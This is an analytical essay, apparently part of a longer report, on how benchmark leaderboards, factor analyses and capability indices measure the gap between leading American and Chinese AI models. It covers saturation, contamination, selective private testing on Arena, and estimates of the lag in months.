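Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial data company Bloomberg, publishes a different percentage, which put the gap between American and Chinese models at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had narrowed the gap to about 3%, from 15% earlier in the year.

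The October figure comes from LiveBench, which scores models on questions, puzzles and other tasks. V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model 83.4, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). The difference is 2.3 points, or 2.8% of the Anthropic model's score. The June figure is almost certainly from LiveBench too, because The Next Web mentions the benchmark and gives the same 9% figure for May as the October reports.

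| Date | Leaderboard | Best US score | Best Chinese score | Published gap | What the gap means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Arena | 1,405 | 1,400 | 0.4% | US model expected to win 50.7% of votes |
| March 2026 | Arena | 1,503 | 1,464 | 2.7% | US model expected to win 55.6% of votes |
| October 2026 | LiveBench | 83.4 | 81.1 | 3% | Chinese model earned 2.3 fewer marks out of 100 |

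Unlike an Arena rating, a LiveBench score has a real zero, so percentage differences between scores are meaningful. V4.1 Flash earned about 3% fewer marks than the best American model, but it lost 14% more (18.9 compared with 16.6). The smaller figure may suit someone who wants to know how much work a model can do, but the larger one is more relevant to anyone who has to find and repair its mistakes.

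China Daily gave Bloomberg's 3% and Stanford's 2.7% in the same article without saying they were on different scales. A reader could easily conclude that the gap had hardly changed between March and October, even though Bloomberg's own series fell by four-fifths over the year.

The percentage also compares only the best model on each side. V4.1 Flash came sixth on LiveBench, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. At the launch, DeepSeek also acknowledged that the model was behind the best closed systems at reading complicated images, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. An overall score of 81.1 doesn't show that weakness.

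### When a test becomes too easy

Scores can also converge because a benchmark is saturated, meaning that leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Phan and colleagues built Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many disciplines, to last longer than earlier tests. In January 2025 they reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for its model Fable 5.2. Fable could use tools, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but models had closed most of the gap to a perfect score in 22 months.

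Scores on other tests have risen as quickly. Stanford HAI reports that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering problems, rose from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025.

Saturation makes the gap between models look smaller even if they differ as much as before. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, two older OpenAI models, were about one percentage point apart on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam on which Chinchilla beat Gopher. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten possible answers to each question, they were nine points apart. By early 2026 MMLU-Pro was saturated too. The top 15 models all scored above 87%, and only about four points separated first from fifteenth.

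Faulty questions lower the real maximum further, because a model loses marks for a correct answer when the answer key is wrong. It is less clear how common these questions are. Stanford HAI reports that 42% of questions are invalid in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but this may be a misreading. Its chart labels the figure "Precision@50", which normally means the share of faulty questions among the 50 that looked most suspicious, rather than in the whole test.

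Ratings can also bunch together on Arena, even though it has no maximum rating. When both answers are good enough, the vote depends on tone, layout or chance, even if one model would be far better on requests that few visitors make. Saturation may also partly explain the narrowing gap that Bloomberg reported, if many of the LiveBench questions that the leaders still get wrong are faulty or exceptionally difficult. The two published scores aren't enough to tell whether this is the case.

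### Training for the test

A model can also score well because of contamination, which happens when a test's questions, or close copies of them, get into its training data. The model can then recall answers it could not work out. One way to check for this is to change details that shouldn't matter. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* cites studies in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, moved scores sharply. LiveBench regularly adds new questions to reduce contamination.

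The review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues suggests that many tests are exposed to contamination. Roughly two-fifths of the benchmarks reused material from earlier ones, which is more likely to be in models' training data. More than a quarter included questions chosen because they were easy to obtain. To select the benchmarks, the team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. An AI model cut these to 522, and 29 experts chose the final 445 by hand.

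These percentages are approximate, because two experts who assessed the same paper agreed only moderately well. The papers also predate Humanity's Last Exam. But the finding that few of them used statistical tests is directly relevant to leads of 2 or 3%.

Suppose two models score about 82% on a test of 1,000 questions, with one 2.3 points ahead of the other. If the questions are a random sample and the two results are independent, the standard error is about 1.2 points for each score and 1.7 for the difference between them. The 95% margin of error on the difference is then roughly 3.4 points either way, so the lead could be due to chance. Comparing the models question by question would narrow the margin, but that requires their results on each question, not just their overall scores.

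Developers also choose which results to publish. When DeepSeek launched V4, for example, it used a different set of benchmarks from the one CAISI used for its eight-month estimate.

### The best of 27

Arena should be harder to game than a fixed exam, because its visitors keep asking new questions. Singh and colleagues tested this with records of two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that Arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025.

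Publishing only the best score inflates a rating even when all the versions are equally good. Luck affects every rating, because each comes from a limited number of votes, and picking the highest one also picks the luckiest. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of a small model. One was rated 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them.

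The margin of error on those ratings was about 21 points either way. At that margin, a developer that entered 27 identical copies could expect the best one to be rated about 20 points too high. More votes after the launch should gradually remove this error, but not the advantage of picking the version whose style voters like most. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, the ratings were 1,059 and 1,097. The 38-point difference is almost exactly the lead Stanford reported for the United States, though these ratings came from fewer votes than a leading model gets.

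The paper is less clear about how large the effect is in general. In its summary of a simulation, testing ten versions adds about 100 points to the best score, but in the detailed account, testing 20 versions adds about 50. The experiments with real votes are better evidence.

Developers can also learn from the requests that Arena sends to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. The requests are partly predictable, because 7.3% of those from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025.

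To find out how much this data could help, the team trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of material, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it from Arena. An AI judge compared their answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult requests from Arena users. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the one with 30% won 42.7%, and the one with 70% won 49.9%. Their MMLU scores were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so adding Arena data did not improve performance on that test.

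Singh and colleagues conclude that the improvement was specific to Arena. The experiment only partly supports this, because MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. A model could become much better at answering ordinary requests, which is useful, without knowing any more chemistry or law. The result still shows that a developer can gain many places on Arena without its model improving at everything.

Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that Arena was showing Cohere's model to visitors less often than rival models. Their commercial interest doesn't account for the results of the experiment with identical copies.

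These practices probably favoured the United States in the comparison between countries. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon benefited most from private testing, and many leading Chinese models are open-weight. If Arena still allowed such testing in March 2026, part of the 39-point lead may have come from better access to the test. The records end eleven months earlier, so they can't show whether Arena still allowed it.

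### Full marks at the Olympiad

Single achievements make even better headlines than rankings. In July 2026, AFP reported that AI systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and the social media firm Xiaohongshu, had scored 100% on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores, according to NDTV.

The contest is a demanding test of mathematical reasoning, and full marks on new problems are strong evidence of that ability. But both systems got full marks, so the result doesn't show which is better. It is also a poor guide to which company has the best general model. Neither Huawei nor Xiaohongshu had the top Chinese model in Arena's March ratings or on LiveBench in October.

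A model that can do something very hard can't safely be assumed to do something easy. Stanford HAI notes that Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with 35 points out of 42. On ClockBench, a test of reading clock faces, the best model was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people, though later models may do better. A human gold medallist can almost certainly read a clock, because people learn to do that long before they write proofs, but AI models don't learn in that order.

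Olympiad problems are also unlike most work. They are short, every contestant gets the same complete information, and a marker can tell whether a proof is right. An engineer repairing a power station has to diagnose the fault, often with information missing, and may not know for weeks whether the repair worked. A government that wanted to compare models for such work would learn more from a trial at a power station than from Olympiad results.

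### The case for leaderboards

Leaderboard scores are poor units of ability, but they are often good enough to rank models. Singh and colleagues produced distortions of 17 and 38 points with real votes. In May 2023, GPT-4 led Vicuna-13B, the best open-weight model of the time, by 174 points, which implies an expected win rate of 73%. An error of 38 points would not have changed their order, but it could have erased almost all of the American lead of March 2026.

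Agreement between different tests makes an ordering more credible. Arena ranks models by visitors' preferences, while LiveBench marks their answers to set questions. An Anthropic model comes first on both, with the best Chinese model some way below it, though the results are from different dates. Voters' taste in style could explain this result on Arena but not on LiveBench. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* similarly argues for using many flawed benchmarks, since their separate errors should partly cancel out. This works less well if the benchmarks share the same flaw, such as contamination from the same websites.

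Preferences are also worth measuring for their own sake. Many requests have no single right answer, and a fixed exam can't measure whether an explanation is clear or a letter has the right tone. Because voters don't know which model wrote each answer, a famous name shouldn't sway them.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper about AI, objects that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find answers to typical questions, not how well models perform long and consequential tasks. It is right about long tasks, since Arena limits requests to 12,000 characters. Arena's visitors are also disproportionately software developers, and one released sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. But "persuasive" is too dismissive. Someone who asks for a short computer program can run it before voting,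 and someone who asks for a clearer paragraph is usually the best judge of whether they got one.

Replacing leaderboards would be difficult because the alternatives also have drawbacks. If a test's questions are public, anyone can check the results, but developers can train on the questions. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but outsiders then have to trust whoever runs the test. Experts can judge long pieces of work, but they are slow and expensive. Singh and colleagues want to reform Arena rather than abandon it. They propose that it publish every score, including those from private tests, and limit each developer to a small number of private versions at a time, such as three.

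Singh and colleagues also want Arena to be more careful about removing models, because removals can distort the ranking. The Bradley-Terry model can rank two models that have never met if both have faced the same opponent, but only if the contests test roughly the same thing. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 contests among four invented models, first mostly on one kind of task and then mostly on another. When they removed one model halfway through, the final order changed completely. On the real site, they found that Arena had, without announcing it, almost stopped showing visitors 205 of the 243 models. Comparisons between current models are therefore more reliable than comparisons with models that visitors stopped seeing years ago.

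### What an ordering supports

With those precautions, the Arena ratings support the narrow claim that in March 2026, visitors slightly preferred the best American model's answers to the best Chinese model's. Together with LiveBench, they make it likely that the best public American model was better overall at the kinds of text task these leaderboards cover. A company choosing a chatbot could reasonably use them to make a shortlist.

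The 39-point gap on the public leaderboard doesn't mean that Chinese models were 97.3% as capable as American ones. It also doesn't show how long a Chinese developer would need to catch up, since 39 points could represent a few weeks of progress or most of a year. The leaderboard excludes models that companies have kept private.

Even the order of models on a leaderboard may be wrong for a particular job. For example, an intelligence agency that wants to know whether a foreign model can find flaws in the agency's software has to test the model on similar software.

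## Can general intelligence be put on one scale?

Leaderboards compare models on particular tests, but people who ask which country is ahead usually mean AI in general. Combining scores from many tests into one number makes sense only if the tests measure something in common. Psychologists faced the same problem when testing people more than a century ago, and AI researchers have borrowed their methods.

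### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even ones that looked unrelated. He proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence or *g*, contributes to performance on all the tests. The statistical version of this idea is a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tests.

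To look for a general factor, researchers often use principal component analysis. They rescale the tests so that all have the same average and spread, then find the weighted sum of scores, called the first component, that varies most from one test-taker to the next. If this component accounts for 50% of the variance, one number per test-taker can reproduce half of the variation in the table of scores. With ten unrelated tests, it would account for only about 10%. In people, it typically accounts for 40 to 60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

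The pattern is at least as strong in AI models. Epoch AI compared how models rank on more than a dozen benchmarks, using a correlation that is 1 when models rank in the same order on two benchmarks and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics benchmark almost as well as its rank on another mathematics benchmark does.

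Factor analyses give similar results. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, on 12 benchmarks, and found that the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. These results partly overlap, because both studies took their scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. But an older study by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer cites, found a factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance across 591 models.

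A general factor is also useful for prediction. Zhu withheld the scores on each of four benchmarks in turn, all of which imitate paid work or long computer tasks, and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variance. Describing each model with three factors instead of one average raised this to 81%. One number therefore captured most of the information, though the improvement suggests that it missed some of it.

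### One equation for forty benchmarks

Epoch AI built its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on this regularity. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into the index, using a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Google DeepMind, whose own models appear on the index, paid for the research. The method rests on one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The slope, α, sets how fast scores rise with capability. It is steep if the benchmark's questions are similar in difficulty, and shallow if they range from easy to very hard. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%.

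A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. A model at 130 should score σ(−2), or 12%, while one at 150 should score 88% and one at 160 should score 98%. Going from 140 to 150 adds 38 percentage points to the score, but going from 150 to 160 adds only 10, so under this equation benchmarks saturate as models improve.

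This lets Epoch compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Meta's Llama 2 7B scored 17% and GPT-4 scored 92%. On a harder set of contest problems, GPT-4 scored 1% and GPT-5 scored 87%. GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath, which is harder still. GPT-4 connects the school problems to the contest problems, and GPT-5 connects the contest problems to FrontierMath. In this set of results, Epoch puts Llama 2 7B at 98, GPT-4 at 126 and GPT-5 at 150.

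To find the values, Ho and colleagues started every capability and difficulty at zero. A computer then adjusted them, along with the slopes, until the equation's predictions were as close as possible to 1,324 real scores. The scores came from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation accounted for an average of 81% of the variation. That is a good fit, but the team checked it against the same scores it had used to find the values.

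As with Arena ratings, the zero is arbitrary, because only the difference C − D affects the predicted score. The unit is arbitrary too, because changing the slope can cancel out any stretching of the scale. In the original paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65, which is 46% higher. Epoch AI later rescaled the index to put the two models at 130 and 150, so GPT-5 is now 15% higher. Both percentages depend on the choice of scale, so neither measures how much more capable GPT-5 is.

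The method resembles item response theory, which normally uses the answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues had to treat each benchmark as one large question because many developers publish only overall scores. So splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the index without adding any information.

Flaws in its benchmarks also affect the index. Epoch says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models train harder for well-known tests, so the index may understate how far those models trail proprietary ones. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so the index may also understate the American lead.

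### How old models inflate the factor

The high correlations between benchmarks are weaker evidence for a single scale of general intelligence than they look. If a school tested pupils aged five to eighteen in spelling, arithmetic and high jump, the results would all correlate strongly, because older pupils are better at all three. But among the eighteen-year-olds alone, a good speller might be no better than average at high jump.

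Tables of AI scores mix old and new models in the same way. One benchmark in Epoch's correlation study covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Epoch acknowledges that models so far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any test, and that scores on benchmarks covering a shorter period might correlate less.

A stylised example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model's score in any domain is the sum of its general ability and a separate ability specific to that domain, and that the two are unrelated. Across all models, old and new, general ability has a spread (standard deviation) of 10 and domain-specific ability has a spread of 4. Variance is the square of the spread, so the general factor's share is:

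10² / (10² + 4²) = 100 / 116 ≈ 86%

Now take only the leading models, whose general ability has a spread of 2. Their domain-specific abilities vary as much as before:

2² / (2² + 4²) = 4 / 20 = 20%

The general factor has shrunk from 86% to 20% only because the comparison no longer includes the weak models. A researcher with the full table would conclude that one number describes AI models very well, but someone choosing between the leaders would find that it explains little of how they differ.

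The effect is smaller in real data. In Zhu's study, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. When Zhu removed the part of every score that release date could predict, the general factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 configurations, the size of this fall is very uncertain, and its 95% interval includes zero. Krakauer made a similar correction for 19 models on five benchmarks, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%.

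Among older open models, size helps explain why scores on different tests are correlated, as release date does in Zhu's data. The thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found that a conventional factor analysis produced a dominant factor that mostly tracked the number of parameters. Zhu reports that removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. The thesis therefore proposes a statistical model in which size affects several distinct capabilities, which in turn affect scores. This model predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the existing methods.

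Correcting for release date can also remove real differences in ability, because newer models are better. But comparisons between countries usually involve models available at the same time, and the uncorrected figures exaggerate how well one number describes those models. Even the corrected figures may be too high. Developers release small, cheap models alongside their best ones, so models from a single month can still vary widely in general ability.

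### Did reasoning models split the factor?

Krakauer looked for a change over time by analysing models from three periods separately, using four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. It accounted for 80% among seven models from the following six months, and 64% among models released after September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. He interprets the decline as a sign that models are becoming more specialised.

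The last period has only four models, so the 64% is very uncertain. With four models, the first component must account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores are random. Saturation could also have lowered the figure, because by late 2024 the best models scored close to the maximum on some of these tests, where small differences are partly chance.

When Krakauer added the models in order of release and analysed them all together, the first component stayed above 90% throughout. Neither this result nor the fall to 64% shows whether he is right about specialisation. The early, weak models inflate the pooled figure, while models from a single period have a narrower range of general ability, so their first component should be smaller even if none has specialised. Settling the question would take several dozen recent models and tests that none of them has saturated.

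### A second dimension called Claudiness

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives better evidence of specialisation. It uses the data behind the ECI but keeps only benchmarks created since 2023. The first component explained about half of the variance, compared with 79.4% in Zhu's analysis. The choice of tests probably accounts for part of the difference. Epoch's set included video, games and computer use, while Zhu left the only benchmark with images out of the main analysis because too few models had been tested on it.

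The next-largest component gave positive weights to tests in which a model carries out office work or operates a computer, and negative weights to tests of video, physical intuition and very hard mathematics. Epoch named this component "Claudiness". The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

The Claudiness component was only slightly larger than one that random data would produce, so the statistical evidence alone is weak. But it matches what Anthropic has said and done about its priorities, and Ho and colleagues found similar signs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a software engineering benchmark than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

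Haznitrama and colleagues found a larger gap between text and images. They adapted three psychological tests for ten models. One test uses puzzles in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. Scores on the picture version barely correlated (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. On a task that requires keeping track of hidden tokens, GPT-5 scored 0.631 from images alone and 0.989 when the same images came with text. The average over all three tests did correlate strongly with the standard benchmarks (0.86), though ten models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

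Epoch describes two possible reasons why benchmark scores correlate. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve them all at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

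Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed that test scores could correlate because each test draws on many small abilities, some of which other tests also use. A general factor would then summarize the scores fairly without corresponding to any single thing in the brain. Most AI models are also alike because they share a basic design and learn from much of the same internet text.

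The answer matters for national comparisons. In the deep world, a country with the best general model would probably also have the best model for military planning or drug discovery. In the contingent world, a country that was behind overall could lead in a chosen field by spending more on training for it. Epoch's analyst considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world. The analyst thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, but notes that this spending would also make sense if training on one task improved performance on others.

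### Why the assumed curve sets the size of a gap

Even if one ability explained every benchmark score, differences in that ability would still be hard to measure. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that nobody has an interval scale for AI capability. It criticizes the ECI because the assumed shape of the S-curve determines the distances between models.

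Suppose three models score 50%, 88% and 98% on one benchmark. The table compares the gaps between them under three curves. The normal curve here is the cumulative form of the bell curve. It is S-shaped like the logistic and often fits scores about as well.

| Assumed curve | Gap from 50% to 88% | Gap from 88% to 98% | Upper gap divided by lower gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.99 | 1.90 | 0.95 |
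| Normal | 1.17 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Straight line | 38 | 10 | 0.26 |

All three curves put the models in the same order, but the gaps between models differ. Under the logistic curve, the top model is about as far above the middle one as the middle one is above the bottom, while under the normal curve the upper gap is a quarter smaller than the lower one. The straight line describes saturated tests poorly, but people use it when they subtract one percentage from another.

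IQ has the same weakness. Test designers traditionally rank people by their total scores and fit the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100. The gap from 85 to 100 equals the gap from 130 to 145 because the designers chose that curve, and nobody has found that the two gaps are equal differences in intelligence.

Epoch, by contrast, says its index is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should "in theory" be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. If the logistic curve is right, the equation justifies a narrower claim: for a benchmark with a given slope, a ten-point rise in capability has the same effect on the odds of success anywhere on the scale. How impressive that rise is has to be judged separately.

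Epoch could try to avoid the problem by using only benchmarks with the same slope. The index would then measure the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, as chess ratings measure the odds of winning. But chess players want to win games, while governments and companies rarely care about benchmark questions for their own sake. The essay calls such an index "the right ruler for the wrong thing". Doubling a model's odds on programming questions may not double its value to a company that writes software.

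The choice of tests can also distort the scale. Benchmark designers write questions that distinguish between the models available at the time, and since 2024 many have written tests of mathematics, programming and long reasoning. According to the essay, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. If new tests suit new models, part of an apparent jump in general capability may come from a change in which skills count as general.

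According to the essay, the curve has little effect on the overall picture. Replacing each model's ECI with its rank would produce a similar chart, because the two correlate at about 0.97. The curve matters most for small differences, such as the gap between two versions of the same model. People also argue about these small differences when they compare the leading American and Chinese models.

### What theory can and can't supply

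Temperature was once in a similar position. Early thermometers could rank objects by hotness, but the spacing of the degrees depended on the liquid in the tube until thermodynamics defined temperature independently of any particular liquid. A theory of intelligence might do the same for AI, and several researchers have tried to build one.

Any such theory has to deal with the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s. These show that if every possible problem counts equally, all methods of learning or searching do equally well on average. For example, a program might see three binary digits and have to predict the fourth. It could repeat the last digit or switch it. Each strategy is right on eight of the 16 possible four-digit sequences, and so is any other strategy.

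The theorems are compatible with general intelligence, though some people take them to mean it is impossible. They count all sequences equally, and nearly all of those sequences are noise, with no pattern to learn. The real world has regularities, such as gravity and grammar, and a system that exploits them can beat one that doesn't on almost every problem people care about. The theorems show that a ranking of general ability always depends on how much each problem counts.

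Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a way to weight the problems in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define a machine's intelligence as its performance across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more:

U = Σ 2^(−K) × V

V is the average total reward that the machine earns in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment, and each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs 20 bits counts about a thousandth as much as one that needs 10. The measure has a true zero, for a machine that earns no reward in any environment, and it does not refer to human abilities.

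However, the length of a program depends on the programming language (technically, the reference machine). Suppose only two environments mattered, a board game and a market. In one language the game takes 10 bits to describe and the market takes 12, so the game has four times the weight. Machine A scores 0.9 in the game and 0.1 in the market, and machine B scores the reverse. A's weighted total is nearly three times B's. In another language, which describes the market in 10 bits and the game in 12, B's total is nearly three times A's.

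A program written in one language can always run in another with a translator, so the shortest programs for the same task in the two languages never differ in length by more than the length of the translator. But even a ten-bit difference can change a test's weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter's theory replaces an arbitrary choice of tests with a choice of language, and no fact about intelligence determines which language is correct.

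There is also no program that can calculate the measure exactly, since that would require finding the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes the definition hard to turn into a test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, as a reason to give simpler environments more weight. This objection is strong for national comparisons, because a country's power grid is very complicated to describe, yet the ability to defend it matters far more than skill at a simple game.

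François Chollet, a software engineer who designs puzzles to test AI, questioned in 2019 whether high scores show intelligence. In Krakauer's summary of the argument, benchmarks measure skill, and a developer can produce skill with enough training data. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills from limited experience. If two students get the same mark in Swedish, one after ten weeks of lessons and the other after ten years in Stockholm, the mark shows that they are equally skilled but not which of them learns languages faster.

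The distinction between skill and learning efficiency is sound, but it undermines benchmarks less than it first appears to. For most present uses, skill is the right thing to measure. A hospital that needs X-rays read doesn't care whether the model learned from a thousand examples or a billion. Learning efficiency matters more when a task is new or examples are scarce, as they might be in a war or a pandemic, but it is hard for outsiders to measure because the leading developers don't publish their training data.

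### Ten abilities instead of one

Another approach describes a model by a profile of several abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from decades of factor analysis.

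The profile covers general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. Each counts for 10% of the AGI Score, and 100% means AGI. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the list leaves out six physical or sensory domains of the human theory because it is designed for digital systems. A model could therefore score 100% without being able to control a robot's hand.

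The profile can reveal a gap that a leaderboard would hide, but adding up the scores hides it again. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% for speed and zero for storing long-term memories. Its speed adds nine points to the total even though it can't retain anything new between sessions, which Reynolds says is true of many current models. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects that a plain average lets an exceptional ability make up for a missing one.

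Other formulas would penalize the missing ability more. A model that scores 90% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth has an ordinary average of 81%, but its geometric average, the tenth root of the product of its scores, is zero. The ordinary average suits a user who can make up for the model's poor memory with a notebook or a database, while the geometric average suits a job that fails without every ability. Since different users need different formulas, the ten separate scores are more useful than either average.

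If one model scores higher than another on all ten abilities in a profile, it comes out ahead whatever positive weights are chosen. If each model leads on some abilities, the order may depend on the choice of weights.

### What one score can do

How much to trust a single score depends on how far apart the models are. In the stylised example, domain-specific ability had a spread of 4. If that ability follows a bell curve, a model that is 20 points ahead in general ability will do better in a given domain more than 99.9% of the time, while a model that is two points ahead will do better only 64% of the time. The two-point lead is real, but it is a poor guide to which model will do better at a particular job.

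Epoch AI's index shows the same contrast. In one set of results, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, with a 90% range of 133.0 to 138.0. OpenAI's o3, released seven months later, scored 147.1, with a range of 145.3 to 148.5. The ranges are far apart, so o3 is almost certainly more capable on these benchmarks. The version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro released only about two weeks before o3 scored lower, at 144.6, but its range of 142.6 to 147.3 overlaps with o3's.

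Small gaps between models can also change because, as Epoch warns, new results can slightly shift a model's score even when its own results stay the same. Another of Epoch's tables gives o3 a score of about 144, three points lower, which is a larger difference than the 2.4 points between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models in late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of one another on their original scale, while GPT-5 scored 0.56 units above GPT-4.5. An index can reliably place such a group above the models of two years earlier, but it can't reliably show how much better the first model is than the fifth, or whether its lead will hold on a task outside the index.

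Ranking models that are far apart in ability is still useful for comparing countries. If a Chinese model scores clearly above the best American model of one year and clearly below the best of the next, it matches a level that American models reached roughly between those two dates. This comparison works even if a one-point difference doesn't represent the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale.

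## How many months separate the leading American and Chinese models?

Analysts often measure the American lead in months because everyone understands the unit and the calculation requires little more than a ranking of models and their release dates. An analyst finds the American model that matches the best Chinese one and counts back to the American model's release. In the spring and summer of 2026, this method produced estimates of the Chinese lag ranging from about five weeks to eight months.

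### Looking back and looking ahead

The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Published scores are enough to measure the backward-looking gap, but the forward-looking gap can only be forecast.

OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 show how the forward-looking and backward-looking gaps are related. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and R1 matched several of its benchmark scores on 20 January 2025. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, counts this as a gap of 4.3 months. That was the forward-looking gap in September, but nobody could have known it until January, when it became the backward-looking gap.

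Most published figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, but governments usually care more about how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two gaps are equal if both sides improve at the same steady pace, but they can differ a lot otherwise. For example, a cyclist who crosses a bridge ten minutes after the leader may need twenty minutes to reach the leader's present position if she climbs the hill beyond the bridge more slowly.

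Two models rarely get the same score, so the analyst also has to decide which American model counts as the match. Suppose the best American model scores 100 in January, a new one scores 120 in July, and a Chinese model scores 110 in October. The gap is nine months counting from the January model and three from the July model. A straight line between the two American scores passes 110 in April, which gives a gap of six months.

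Another method is to draw a trend line through each country's leading models and measure how far apart the lines are in time. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers this method because it depends less on when models happen to be released. However, a trend line can hide a sudden change, such as one exceptionally good model.

### CAISI's eight months

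In May 2026, CAISI used trend lines to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It tested the model on nine benchmarks in five domains.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
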